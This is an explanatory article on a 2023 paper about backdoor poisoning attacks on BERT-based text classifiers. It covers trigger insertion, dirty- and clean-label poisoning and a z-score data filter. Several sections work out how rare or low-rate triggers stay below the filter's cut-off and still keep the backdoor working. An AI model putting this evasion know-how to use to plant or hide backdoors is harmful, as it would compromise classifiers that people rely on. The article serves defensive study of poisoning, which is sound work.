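# Backdoor Poisoning as Spurious Correlation: The 2023 Paper by Xuanli He, Trevor Cohn and Colleagues

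## Background: backdoor poisoning and spurious correlation

In 2023 Xuanli He of University College London and four researchers at the University of Melbourne (Qiongkai Xu, Jun Wang, Benjamin Rubinstein and Trevor Cohn) published *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, a paper about an attack on text classifiers. A text classifier is a program trained on thousands of labelled examples to sort texts under labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Someone who can slip altered examples into the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the classifier works normally until a text contains a pattern the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The five researchers argue that such a backdoor is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task.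 Language researchers had long studied spurious correlations. If the five are right, tools for finding these correlations should find backdoors too, and they use one such tool, a statistic called the z-score, to filter training data.

Cohn, the last-named author, is a professor in the University of Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems, according to the university's *Prof Trevor Cohn* page. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, he was at Google DeepMind by then. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) lists his affiliations as Google Research and Melbourne. He had earlier worked on poisoning attacks. In *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues, including Cohn and Rubinstein, made a translation system attach slurs or misinformation to chosen names and things,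 with poisoned data that made up 0.02% of its training set.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

To plant a backdoor in a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, an attacker picks a trigger, the pattern that will activate the backdoor, and a target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. For example, the trigger could be the meaningless string "mb" and the target label "negative". The attacker inserts "mb" into some favourable reviews in the training data and changes their labels to negative. A model trained on this data still learns to tell praise from complaint, because thousands of ordinary reviews remain. It also learns to associate "mb" with "negative", since nearly every example that contains the string has that label. Anyone can then get a glowing review labelled negative by adding "mb" to it, while people who never type "mb" will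 notice nothing wrong.

This is a backdoor poisoning attack, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The example is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes both the texts and their labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only texts that already belong under the target label and leaves their labels unchanged, which makes the tampering harder to spot by reading the data.

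Researchers measure the outcome with two percentages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, computed on texts whose true label is different. For example, if a tester adds "mb" to 1,000 positive reviews and the model labels 950 of them negative, the ASR is 95%. Clean accuracy (CACC) is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants both numbers high, because a drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack. A defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing the CACC.

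The poisoning rate can be tiny. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020), another paper that Cohn co-wrote, 32 poisoned examples in a training set of 200,000 (0.016%) were enough to make a translation system vulnerable to the attack. In the same experiments, the attack failed when only the initial training data was poisoned and the system was later trained on clean data. Few developers can count on having clean data, however, because much training text comes from web crawls and other unvetted sources, where attackers can insert poisoned examples.

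Three attacks on text classifiers appear throughout the experiments on this subject, and they differ in the kind of trigger.

Researchers designed BadNet in 2017 for image classifiers, and others later adapted it to text. In the version that He and colleagues test, the attacker inserts one, three or five rare nonsense strings, such as "cf" and "mb", at random places in a text.

InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence, again at a random place. For film reviews the sentence is "I watched this movie", which few readers would find suspicious. For the other datasets it is the proverb "no cross, no crown".

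The Syntactic attack inserts nothing into the text, but uses paraphrasing software to rewrite all of it in a sentence structure that is rare in the training data, an opening subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. This structure is the trigger, so the poisoned texts need not share any particular word. The rewriting can be rough. In one published example, "it 's a charming and often affecting journey" becomes "when he 's charming, he 's charming".

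### Spurious correlation

The standard example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues reported that in the popular datasets for this task, negation words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" are disproportionately common in examples labelled as contradictions. Models learn this pattern and rely on it instead of comparing the two sentences. Given the premise "The street is empty" and the hypothesis "There is nobody in the street", such a model is liable to answer "contradiction", even though the hypothesis follows from the premise.

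A test set drawn from the same source won't expose the fault, because it has the same surplus of negated contradictions, so the shortcut raises the score there too. The model fails only on cases where the correlation doesn't hold. Similarly, a backdoored classifier does well on ordinary data and makes errors only on inputs with a particular feature. The 2023 paper starts from this resemblance.

Some correlations are harder to classify as spurious than others. The link between "nobody" and "contradiction" is an easy case. The word "amazing" in a film review is harder, because reviews that contain it really are positive more often than not. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued that for tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no individual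 feature, taken alone, carries any information about the label. With two labels, each must have a probability of exactly 0.5 given the presence of any particular word. The label then depends on how the words combine.

Gardner and colleagues treat "amazing" this way because a competent speaker knows the word can appear in a negation, a metaphor or sarcasm, and so wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The correlation reflects how people tend to write film reviews. Gardner and colleagues grant that a developer who only wants an accurate review classifier does well to exploit it. Their standard applies to someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. This restriction matters for what follows because the owner of a spam filter or a review classifier usually only wants accuracy.

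Real datasets don't meet the standard, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose that "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative texts if nobody interfered. The people who assemble the dataset have a habit, though: when they come across a negative text with "amazing" in it, they reject it with probability r and draw another. (Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that annotators actually think this way, only that the results look much as if they did.) For every 100 positive texts with the word, 100 × (1 − r) negative ones then survive, so the share of positives among texts containing "amazing" is

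1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5, and approaches 1 as r does. It doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so extra data cannot remove the artifact. Collecting ten times as many texts from the same people would only measure the same skewed share more precisely.

More data makes the problem worse in one respect. If r is only 0.1, 52.6% of the texts with "amazing" are positive. Among 100 such texts, the excess over one half is about half a standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. Among 10,000, it is more than five standard errors. The bias is the same size, but a statistician can now detect it easily, and a model can learn it just as easily. The z-score is this gap between observed and expected frequency, measured in standard errors. Gardner and colleagues proposed it as a test for artifacts.

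They ran the test on SNLI, a widely used inference dataset, for each of some 28,000 words, with a strict correction for making so many comparisons. A very large number of words failed, in addition to the well-known negations. "There" and "near" leaned towards entailment, and "for" and "to" towards neutral. To see whether models learn such slight leanings, they gave trained models single-word inputs. On SNLI, the models' average confidence in a label was between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points higher for words with a high z-score for that label than for words with a low one. On RTE, another inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. So a dataset that no attacker has touched already contains many skewed words, and a defender who looks for triggers by their skew will have to distinguish the triggers from these words.

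### Earlier links between the two ideas

He and colleagues credit an earlier paper, Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), with connecting backdoors to spurious correlation, though only "cursorily" and without a specific remedy. "Cursorily" is accurate, since the connection takes up one sentence in the related-work section, where Manoj and Blum suggest that a backdoor works by "exploiting spurious or non-robust features". The mathematics in the rest of their paper is more relevant to the connection than that sentence is.

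Manoj and Blum's main example is a linear classifier with more input features than the real data use. Clean examples leave the weights on the unused features undetermined. An attacker can therefore add a trigger along one of these features and choose any label for the poisoned examples, and the classifier will fit them while still classifying every clean example correctly. They generalise this into memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier could label arbitrarily while still behaving correctly on real data. In their framework, a backdoor attack is possible if this capacity, counted over the triggers open to the attacker, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. They also show, consistent with the translation results, that the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training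 set, so the poisoned examples can be a tiny fraction of a large enough set.

A string like "mb", which never appears in ordinary reviews, is close to a textbook example of an unused feature. "I watched this movie" fits that description less well because all of its words occur in ordinary reviews. It is better described as a common feature with a skewed label, as in Gardner and colleagues.

Manoj and Blum also show that, under their assumptions, filtering enough of the poisoned examples out of a training set and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems, in the sense that a method for solving either yields a method for solving the other. This gives some theoretical support to cleaning the data first. However, the proofs limit the proportion of poison to a third in one direction and a sixth in the other, and they assume that the defender knows in advance every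 change the attacker might make. A defender facing an unfamiliar kind of trigger doesn't know this. The theorems also don't deal specifically with z-scores.

A closer precursor is *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022), a paper mainly about a clean-label attack of the same name. Like the 2023 paper, *BITE* describes backdoors as spurious correlations between the target label and words in the training data, and it measures the strength of those correlations with the z-score, citing Gardner and colleagues. It also proposes a defence, DeBITE, which treats every word with a z-score above 3 as a possible trigger and deletes it. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, with 5% of the training data poisoned, DeBITE modestly reduced the ASR, from 49.9% to 33.9% for the Syntactic attack and from 66.2% to 56.7% for BITE.

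The name DeBITE and the threshold of 3 come from the paper's third version, of May 2023. An earlier version has a similar, unnamed defence with a threshold of 4, which applies the deletion at test time to the texts that users submit. It reduced the success rate of the Syntactic attack from 49.9% to 34.3% and that of BITE from 69.3% to 44.0%, while lowering clean accuracy by just under two points. The starting figure for BITE differs between the versions, so the results don't show which variant of the defence is better.

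DeBITE deletes words but keeps the texts they came from, whereas the filter of He and colleagues deletes whole training examples and can use grammatical structure as well as words. The four rival defences in their experiments don't include DeBITE, so their results don't show how much these changes improve on it. Their paper cites BITE once, in a list of data-poisoning attacks.

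## The 2023 argument and the filter built on it

Xuanli He and colleagues argue that an attacker who ties "mb" to "negative" has to skew the labels of the texts that contain the string, and that anyone who has the data can measure this skew. Ordinary words also lean towards one label, they argue, but much less, so a trigger should be an extreme outlier. A defender can find it by counting, delete the texts that contain it, and train a classifier on the rest.

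Most of this is hard to dispute for a dirty-label attack with a fixed trigger, but the claim about ordinary words has to be tested on data. He and colleagues plotted the z-scores of the words in four datasets, first clean and then under each of the three attacks. On SST-2, the film-review dataset, the outliers under BadNet and InsertSent were the trigger words. The Syntactic attack has no trigger words, but some words still became outliers, probably because the paraphrasing software keeps opening sentences with "when" and "if". He and colleagues describe these outliers as perceptible "when juxtaposed with benign data", but a defender who has only the poisoned dataset has no benign version to compare it with.

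### The z-score

For any feature and label, the score is

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

where n is the number of training examples that contain the feature, p̂ is the share of those examples that have the label, and p0 is the share to expect if the feature had no connection with the label. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation from p0 in n examples. A text counts once, however often the word occurs in it, whereas Gardner and colleagues counted each occurrence separately.

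If a trigger appears in 2,000 examples of a two-label dataset with p0 = 0.5, and 1,980 of those examples have the target label, then p̂ is 0.99, the standard error is about 0.011, and z is about 43.8. An ordinary word that also appears in 2,000 examples, 1,200 of them with the target label, has a z-score of about 8.9. That is overwhelming evidence of a skew by the usual standards of statistics, but it is far below the trigger's score. A trigger that appears in only 20 examples, always with the target label, has a z-score of about 4.5, half that of the ordinary word.

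When a trigger is made of common words, some of them correlate with the attacker's label more strongly than others. Suppose 2,000 honest reviews contain "movie" and 100 contain "watched", with half of each group negative. An attacker then inserts "I watched this movie" into 2,000 other reviews and labels them all negative. "Watched" now has a z-score of about 43.6, nearly that of a nonsense string. "Movie" has 3,000 negatives out of 4,000 and a z-score of about 31.6, which is lower because 1,000 honest positive reviews also contain it. The defender needs only one of the inserted words to stand out, since every poisoned text contains all of them.

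He and colleagues follow Gardner and colleagues in assuming a uniform distribution over labels, so p0 is one divided by the number of labels. That gives 0.5 for SST-2 and 0.25 for AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics. The alternative is to use the actual label frequencies in the training data. In a poisoned dataset, these can differ a good deal from the uniform values, because a dirty-label attack moves examples into the target class.

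For example, suppose that half of 10,000 reviews are positive, and an attacker adds a trigger to 2,000 of the positive ones and relabels them as negative, so that 7,000 reviews are now labeled negative. A neutral word such as "the", which appears in 5,000 reviews spread evenly over the dataset, has the label "negative" 70% of the time. With p0 = 0.5, its z-score is 28.3, compared with 44.7 for the trigger. With p0 = 0.7, the actual frequency of negative labels, the z-scores are 0 for "the" and 29.3 for the trigger. The uniform baseline makes harmless common words look suspicious when the poisoning is heavy. He and colleagues do not discuss this effect.

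### The cut-off

A defender still has to choose a cut-off. In preliminary experiments, He and colleagues found that the extreme outliers usually lay 18 or more standard deviations from the mean, and they set the cut-off there. A word's z-score measures how far its label frequency is from p0, in standard errors. The cut-off measures how far that z-score is from the mean z-score of all the words, in standard deviations of those scores, so it is not the same as a cut-off at z = 18. If the z-scores in a dataset have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the filter flags words with a z-score beyond 36 in either direction. It would flag the trigger with a score of 43.8 but not the word with a score of 8.9.

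A relative cut-off has an advantage over a fixed one, such as the threshold of 3 in DeBITE, because it rises with the z-scores. The z-scores of slightly skewed words grow with the amount of data, so a fixed threshold flags more of these words as a dataset grows.

It also limits how many features the filter can flag. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one in 324 of any set of numbers can lie 18 or more standard deviations from their mean (324 is 18 squared). In a vocabulary of 15,000 words, that is at most 46 words, however many an attacker has tampered with. That is ample for five nonsense strings or one inserted sentence, but the limit would be tighter for an attack that spreads its signal over many words.

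He and colleagues say their method has an advantage over its rivals because it needs no poisoned data to set the threshold. This is true for someone who adopts the number 18, but they chose that number by looking at datasets poisoned with known attacks, and the formula does not guarantee that it suits another attack.

### Rare triggers

The trigger in 20 examples scored only 4.5 even though every text that contained it had the target label. No link could be stronger, so 4.5 is the highest score that any feature with 20 appearances can reach. Setting p̂ to 1 in the formula gives this ceiling in general:

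z = √(n(1 − p0) / p0)

With two labels and p0 = 0.5, the ceiling is the square root of n. He and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their formula.

| Examples containing the trigger | Highest possible z, two labels | Highest possible z, four labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| 324 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 54.8 |
| 2,000 | 44.7 | 77.5 |

If no word in a dataset were related to the labels, the z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 1. Real words are related to the labels, so the standard deviation is normally higher. The cut-off for two labels is therefore roughly z = 18 or above, which a trigger in fewer than about 324 examples cannot reach. OLID, one of the datasets that He and colleagues use, has 11,916 training texts for detecting offensive language, so 324 examples are 2.7% of the data. A trigger placed in 1% of the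 texts would have a z-score of at most 10.9.

This would be harmless if models needed hundreds of examples to learn a link, but some learn it from far fewer. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how many the network now rated noticeably more likely to belong to that class. When the pattern was strong random noise, the count rose significantly with only one to three altered training images. With ten classes, a feature in three examples has a z-score of at most 5.2, so a network can learn a correlation that would rank below many innocent ones by z-score. The result doesn't show that three examples would backdoor a text classifier, because a rise in probability doesn't necessarily change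 the network's answer, and noise spread over a whole image is generally easier to learn than a small mark.

The gap may widen as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Most of those experiments concerned general pretraining, where the z-score filter doesn't apply because texts have no labels, but the same dynamics appeared in fine-tuning, when a model later learns a particular task. In a classifier with two labels, a trigger that appears in 250 examples can have a z-score of at most 15.8.

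The relative cut-off also makes an attack that needs a fixed number of examples easier to hide in a large dataset, because the filter responds to something closer to the trigger's share of the data than to its count. Suppose the cut-off is z = 36, so that a trigger must appear in at least 1,296 examples to reach it. If the developer collects 100 times as much data of the same kind, every ordinary word's count rises a hundredfold and its z-score tenfold. The cut-off rises to about 360, and the trigger now needs about 130,000 examples to reach it. This is an idealisation, since a larger dataset also brings in new rare words with small scores, which keep the cut-off from rising as far.

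### Words, grammar and both in turn

He and colleagues apply the score to two kinds of features. Z-Token uses single words. It counts how many training texts contain each word and how many of those have each label, computes the z-scores, lists the words beyond the cut-off and deletes the texts that contain them. He and colleagues also tried the same procedure with pairs of adjacent words.

Z-Tree uses grammar to target attacks such as Syntactic. A program called a parser arranges each sentence into a tree of nested phrases, with the whole sentence at the root and the individual words at the tips. For each word, Z-Tree records the ancestor path, the list of labels from the root down to the word's part of speech, excluding the word itself. In "a very funny film", the path for "very" is ROOT → NP → ADJP → RB, an adverb (RB) inside an adjective phrase (ADJP) inside a noun phrase (NP). "Extremely"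 in "an extremely dull plot" has the same path. Z-Tree then computes z-scores for paths in the same way that Z-Token does for words.

Parsers label a subordinate clause SBAR. In the Syntactic example "when he 's charming, he 's charming", the path to "when" begins ROOT → S → SBAR, where S is a clause. Such paths are rare in clean texts, so they occur mostly in poisoned ones, with the target label. But there are far fewer different paths than different words, and clean and poisoned texts share many paths, so Z-Tree usually deletes more clean texts than Z-Token.

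Z-Seq runs Z-Tree first and then Z-Token on the texts that remain. The order can matter because the first filter changes the data for the second. When He and colleagues ran Z-Token first on SST-2, the Syntactic trigger's grammatical paths no longer stood out afterward, so Z-Tree had nothing to detect. The ceiling on z-scores helps explain this. If an attacker poisons 2,000 examples and the first filter removes 95% of them, the trigger remains in 100 examples and can score no more than 10, even if those 100 are enough to keep the backdoor working.

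It is unclear exactly which examples the method deletes. He and colleagues write that they discard all examples containing the suspicious "label-conditioned features", which could mean every text with the feature, or only those that also have the label associated with it. In *SEEP*, the same five researchers (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) say only that the method removes "all matching training instances", which fits either reading.

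For "mb" the two readings have the same effect, because practically no honest text contains the string. For "movie" they differ. In the example above, 4,000 reviews contain the word: 2,000 poisoned, 1,000 honestly negative and 1,000 honestly positive. Deleting all 4,000 removes 2,000 honest reviews. Deleting only the negative ones removes 1,000 honest reviews, but every remaining review with "movie" in it is then positive. This creates a new spurious correlation as strong as the first, with a z-score of 31.6 in the direction of "positive".

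### What the method does without

Z-Token works by counting and needs only the texts and their labels. Three of the four rival defences in the 2023 experiments first train a classifier on the poisoned data, then examine how it represents each text internally. One of those three also needs a set of texts known to be clean. The fourth uses a separate language model to find words that look out of place. Counting takes less computation, and the defender doesn't have to find clean data before checking for poison.

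He and colleagues call their approach "model-free", but Z-Tree and Z-Seq both rely on Stanza, an existing parser that is itself a trained model. Although the defender doesn't have to train Stanza, the grammatical paths are only as reliable as its parses, which may be wrong for some of the very odd sentences the Syntactic attack produces.

Developers usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning a model that someone else has trained on general text. He and colleagues also assume that this starting model is clean. If it already contains a backdoor, removing every poisoned example from the fine-tuning data may not remove the backdoor.

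### Triggers and natural features

A high z-score is evidence that a feature and a label are associated, but it doesn't show who caused the association. For example, "nobody" is associated with the label "contradiction" in natural language inference data because of how people wrote the examples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature, so no defence can detect backdoors in general.

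Khaddaj and colleagues take their examples from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards the answer "cat". The altered training pictures were unusual but still correctly labelled, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them. In the other example, they changed no training data. The model had learned such a strong link between tennis balls and their label from the ordinary photographs that adding a tennis ball to another picture could make it answer "tennis ball". An attacker can use this link in the same way as a planted one.

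Similar links exist in models that read program code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for "natural backdoors" in code models trained without poisoning, across 44 combinations of model, task and target label, and found that they were common. They trace these backdoors partly to dataset biases, where innocent names in the code happen to go with a particular label. They also found that natural backdoors are weaker than injected ones. This fits the claim that ordinary features have weaker links to labels than triggers do, though a weaker effect on a model is not quite the same as a lower z-score.

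Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defence should choose its assumption openly, and they propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the effect on the trained model of adding one more training example with that feature, compared across features that occur equally often. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each experiment, each on a random part of the data. They then deleted the most suspicious examples, usually 10% of the training set, and retrained the model. In all eight experiments, the retrained model's accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean ones. Clean accuracy fell by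 between 1.6 and 3.3 points.

The z-score filter rests on a similar assumption, that the trigger is the most skewed feature, but it uses word counts instead of training 100,000 models. A z-score rises with the number of appearances whether or not the model still has anything to learn from them, so it favours frequent triggers and misses rare ones. Strength can fail when the trigger is frequent. In one experiment with 5% of the data poisoned, it was little better than chance at picking out the poisoned images, because the models had already learned the backdoor fully and another poisoned example made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues had to train on smaller subsets to make the measure work.

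He and colleagues do not take up this objection, but they could reasonably reply that they don't need to separate malice from accident in every case. They only need triggers to be extreme outliers. They acknowledge that the region beyond the cut-off may also contain benign words, and say they would rather lose clean examples than leave poisoned ones in. If every single-word correlation is spurious, as Gardner and colleagues hold, removing texts with heavily skewed words may even improve the data. But the owner of a review classifier, who is happy to let "amazing" count in a film's favour, would just lose useful examples. The reply also doesn't help against a planted feature like the hat if the attacker keeps it no more skewed than the features around it.

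Xuanli He and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They chose words and grammatical paths to cover the triggers in known attacks, and they expect a "cat-and-mouse game" in which defenders add features as attackers invent triggers. They tried to reproduce a 2022 attack that uses writing style as the trigger, but found no public code and got no reply from its authors, so they did not test it. They also point out that Z-Token partly stops the Syntactic attack although it ignores grammar, so a defender need not know exactly how an attack works. That is encouraging, but it depends on the attack leaving traces in individual words, as the Syntactic attack's paraphrasing software evidently does.

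They also describe their work as an "empirical observational study" and say it needs theoretical analysis to show whether the method extends to other datasets and attacks. A year later, in *SEEP*, He and colleagues listed the 2023 filter among defences that protect only against simple poisoning attacks, such as those that insert words or sentences.

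## How the filter performed in the authors' experiments

He and colleagues presented their results in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in Singapore. The models were small by present standards. Most of the experiments used BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on poisoned data from SST-2, OLID, AG News and QNLI. QNLI has 100,000 training examples, each pairing a question with a sentence, and the classifier must decide whether the sentence answers the question. The researchers tested three attacks (BadNet, InsertSent and Syntactic) on each of the four datasets, twelve combinations in all, and averaged the results over three runs.

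The attacker poisoned 20% of the training set, a rate taken from *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the Syntactic attack. Qi, Li and colleagues had tuned the rate to make the attack succeed as often as possible while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. Few real attackers could rewrite a fifth of a dataset, and such a high rate helps a filter that works by counting because it gives the filter more poisoned examples to count. Lower rates are now common in tests, but the attacks have changed little. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, uses versions of all three attacks and poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class.

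He and colleagues compared their filter with four rival defences:

- PCA, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looks for a statistical trace that poisoned examples leave in a trained model's internal features.
- Clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), groups the activations in the network's last hidden layer to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.
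- ONION deletes a word if a language model finds the text much more predictable without it.
- DAN, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, introduced, flags texts whose internal features lie far from those of texts known to be clean.

ONION and DAN were designed to screen the texts that users submit to a finished model, but Xuanli He and colleagues used them to clean training data. This may have made ONION less effective. When Qi and colleagues applied it to test inputs, it cut BadNet's attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 from 100% to 40.3%, whereas in the 2023 experiments the ASR stayed at 100%.

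### Finding the poisoned examples

Two error rates measure how well a filter separates poisoned training examples from clean ones. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of poisoned examples it keeps, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean examples it removes.

Z-Token, the word filter, had a FAR of 0.0% for BadNet and InsertSent on all four datasets. For Syntactic, the FAR was between 0.5% and 1.2% on three datasets and 25.9% on AG News.

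PCA did no better than chance. If a filter deletes examples at random, its FRR and FAR add up to about 100%. Deleting a third of the examples, for instance, would give an FRR of 33% and a FAR of 67%. PCA's two rates add up to between 98.9% and 102.1% in all twelve combinations.

Z-Tree, the grammar filter, missed between 49.4% and 84.0% of the BadNet examples, unsurprisingly, since it ignores the words themselves. Its results on Syntactic, the attack it was meant for, are more surprising. It did much better than Z-Token, which counts words, on AG News, with a FAR of 8.0%, and slightly better on SST-2. But it did worse on OLID (3.9% against 1.2%) and much worse on QNLI (10.6% against 0.5%).

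Z-Token also removed few clean texts in most cases. Under BadNet, its FRR was 0.0% on three datasets and 3.6% on AG News. Under InsertSent, it was 24.6% on SST-2, probably because the trigger sentence includes "this" and "movie", which many clean film reviews also contain. The trigger on the other datasets, "no cross, no crown", has two much rarer words, and the FRR there was between 0.3% and 5.5%. Heavy poisoning alone can't explain the high rate on SST-2, since BadNet poisoned just as many texts in that dataset and caused no false rejections.

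### Stopping the attacks

For the main test, He and colleagues used Z-Seq, which runs Z-Tree and then Z-Token. They trained a classifier on the remaining data and measured its ASR. The table gives averages over the three attacks and includes DAN, the strongest competing method. The last column gives the benign ASR, which is the success rate against a model that was never poisoned, averaged here from the published figures for each attack.

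| Dataset | No defence | DAN | Z-Seq | Benign ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.6% | 36.3% | 14.0% | 9.6% |
| OLID | 99.9% | 44.2% | 43.1% | 43.4% |
| AG News | 99.8% | 2.5% | 33.6% | 1.8% |
| QNLI | 99.7% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 4.5% |

Z-Seq's best result was on OLID, although its ASR there looks like the worst. The ASR on OLID is the share of offensive posts with a trigger that the model labels "not offensive", and an ordinary classifier often makes that mistake. When BadNet's nonsense strings were added, a model trained without poisoned examples still mislabelled 32.6% of these posts (the benign ASR), so Z-Seq's 32.8% is almost as low as a filter could be expected to reach. For all eight combinations with BadNet or InsertSent, Z-Seq's ASR was below the benign ASR or within about one point of it, which justifies the authors' phrase "near-perfect defence" for these two attacks.

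The Syntactic attack was harder to stop. Z-Seq reached the floor only on OLID, where the floor was high, at 59.0%. Xuanli He and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing damages the texts so much that even a clean model misclassifies them. With Z-Seq, the ASR was 29.7% on SST-2, against a floor of 16.9%, and 19.1% on QNLI, against 3.9%. The floor is only approximate, as the same researchers later reported 10.1% for Syntactic on SST-2 in *SEEP*.

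Z-Seq had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) on three of the four datasets, but its lead over DAN on OLID and QNLI was about a point or less, no more than the variation between runs. Nearly all the difference between the two methods comes from two results against the Syntactic attack. DAN left the ASR at 95.6% on SST-2, and Z-Seq left it at 99.5% on AG News. Across all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, DAN's average was a little lower, at 23.3% against 25.2%.

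DAN, however, requires both clean texts and a set number of examples to delete. He and colleagues let every rival delete as many examples as Z-Seq did, which was a generous allowance when Z-Seq deleted a lot. In *SEEP*, where DAN had a smaller allowance on SST-2, the ASR for BadNet was 100% instead of 9.4%.

### The failure on AG News

Z-Seq caught about 93% of the examples poisoned by the Syntactic attack in AG News, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% without any defence.

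The reason is how much poison there was to begin with. A fifth of 108,000 training texts is 21,600. If the filter misses 7.2% of them, about 1,560 remain among the 66,680 texts that survive, or roughly 2% of the new training set. That was enough. (These counts are estimates, because the published figures don't quite fit together. For InsertSent on QNLI, for instance, the filter supposedly removed all the poison and kept 80,801 examples, when only 80,000 should have been clean.)

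DAN missed 1.1% of the same poison, about 240 texts, and the ASR fell to 5.8%, close to the floor of 4.1%. Catching 99% of the poison instead of 93% made the difference between complete failure and success for the filter. For this attack and dataset, the backdoor therefore needs somewhere between 240 and 1,560 poisoned texts to keep working.

Removing even 99% of the poisoned examples is not enough when the trigger is simpler. Clustering removed 97.5% of the InsertSent examples from SST-2, but the ASR remained at 100%. Z-Tree alone removed 99.5%, leaving about 70, and the ASR was still 100%. A fixed sentence is evidently much easier for a model to learn than a sentence structure. FAR is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows how many poisoned examples it represents and how quickly the model learns the trigger.

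Adding Z-Token to Z-Tree also worked poorly on AG News, reducing the FAR only from 8.0% to 7.2% while raising the FRR from 7.3% to 32.1%. He et al. acknowledge that their method only partly stops the Syntactic attack, especially on AG News, and suggest looking for more advanced features or other defences.

### The cost in data

Z-Seq kept between 55.6% and 80.8% of the training data. A fifth of the data was poisoned, so some of this loss was intended, but much of the discarded text was clean. In the BadNet attack on AG News, Z-Seq discarded 37.6% of the clean examples. Z-Token alone would have discarded 3.6% of them and removed just as much of the poison.

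Averaged over the attacks, clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its value with no defence on every dataset. A defender usually doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, so He and colleagues also ran Z-Seq on unpoisoned data. Accuracy fell most on AG News, by 0.7 points. On OLID it rose by 0.2 points. They suggest this might be because the filter removed spurious correlations, but a change that small could easily be chance.

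BERT has already learned a great deal of English before fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that a classifier can lose a third of its examples without a drop in its overall score. However, the filter removes texts that share particular words or structures, and the classifier might get worse at those texts without the overall score showing it.

On SST-2 and QNLI, Z-Seq was noticeably better than Z-Token in one of six combinations of dataset and attack. For Syntactic on SST-2, the ASR was 29.7% with Z-Seq and 37.3% with Z-Token. In the other five combinations, the two filters were within a percentage point of each other. Z-Token keeps more of the training data, so someone worried mainly about inserted words could reasonably use it instead.

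### Less poison

He and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates, using Syntactic as the attack and Z-Token as the defence. The table shows the ASR.

| Poisoning rate | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, Z-Token | QNLI, no defence | QNLI, Z-Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.6% | 38.2% | 87.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 91.1% | 20.8% | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 23.9% | 98.0% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 95.9% | 37.3% | 99.1% | 19.6% |

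The QNLI results are the paper's best evidence for preferring the filter to its rivals. At poisoning rates of 10% and below, Clustering and DAN hardly reduced the attack success rate, which stayed above 83%, while Z-Token kept it near its minimum. DAN's good results in the main comparison thus depend on an unusually high poisoning rate.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the filter missed 17.1% of the poisoned texts in SST-2. It also discarded 18.7% of the clean texts in SST-2 and 20.6% in QNLI, far more than at 5%. The paper doesn't explain why. With less poison in the data, the filter may have flagged common words, which would catch many poisoned texts along with many clean ones.

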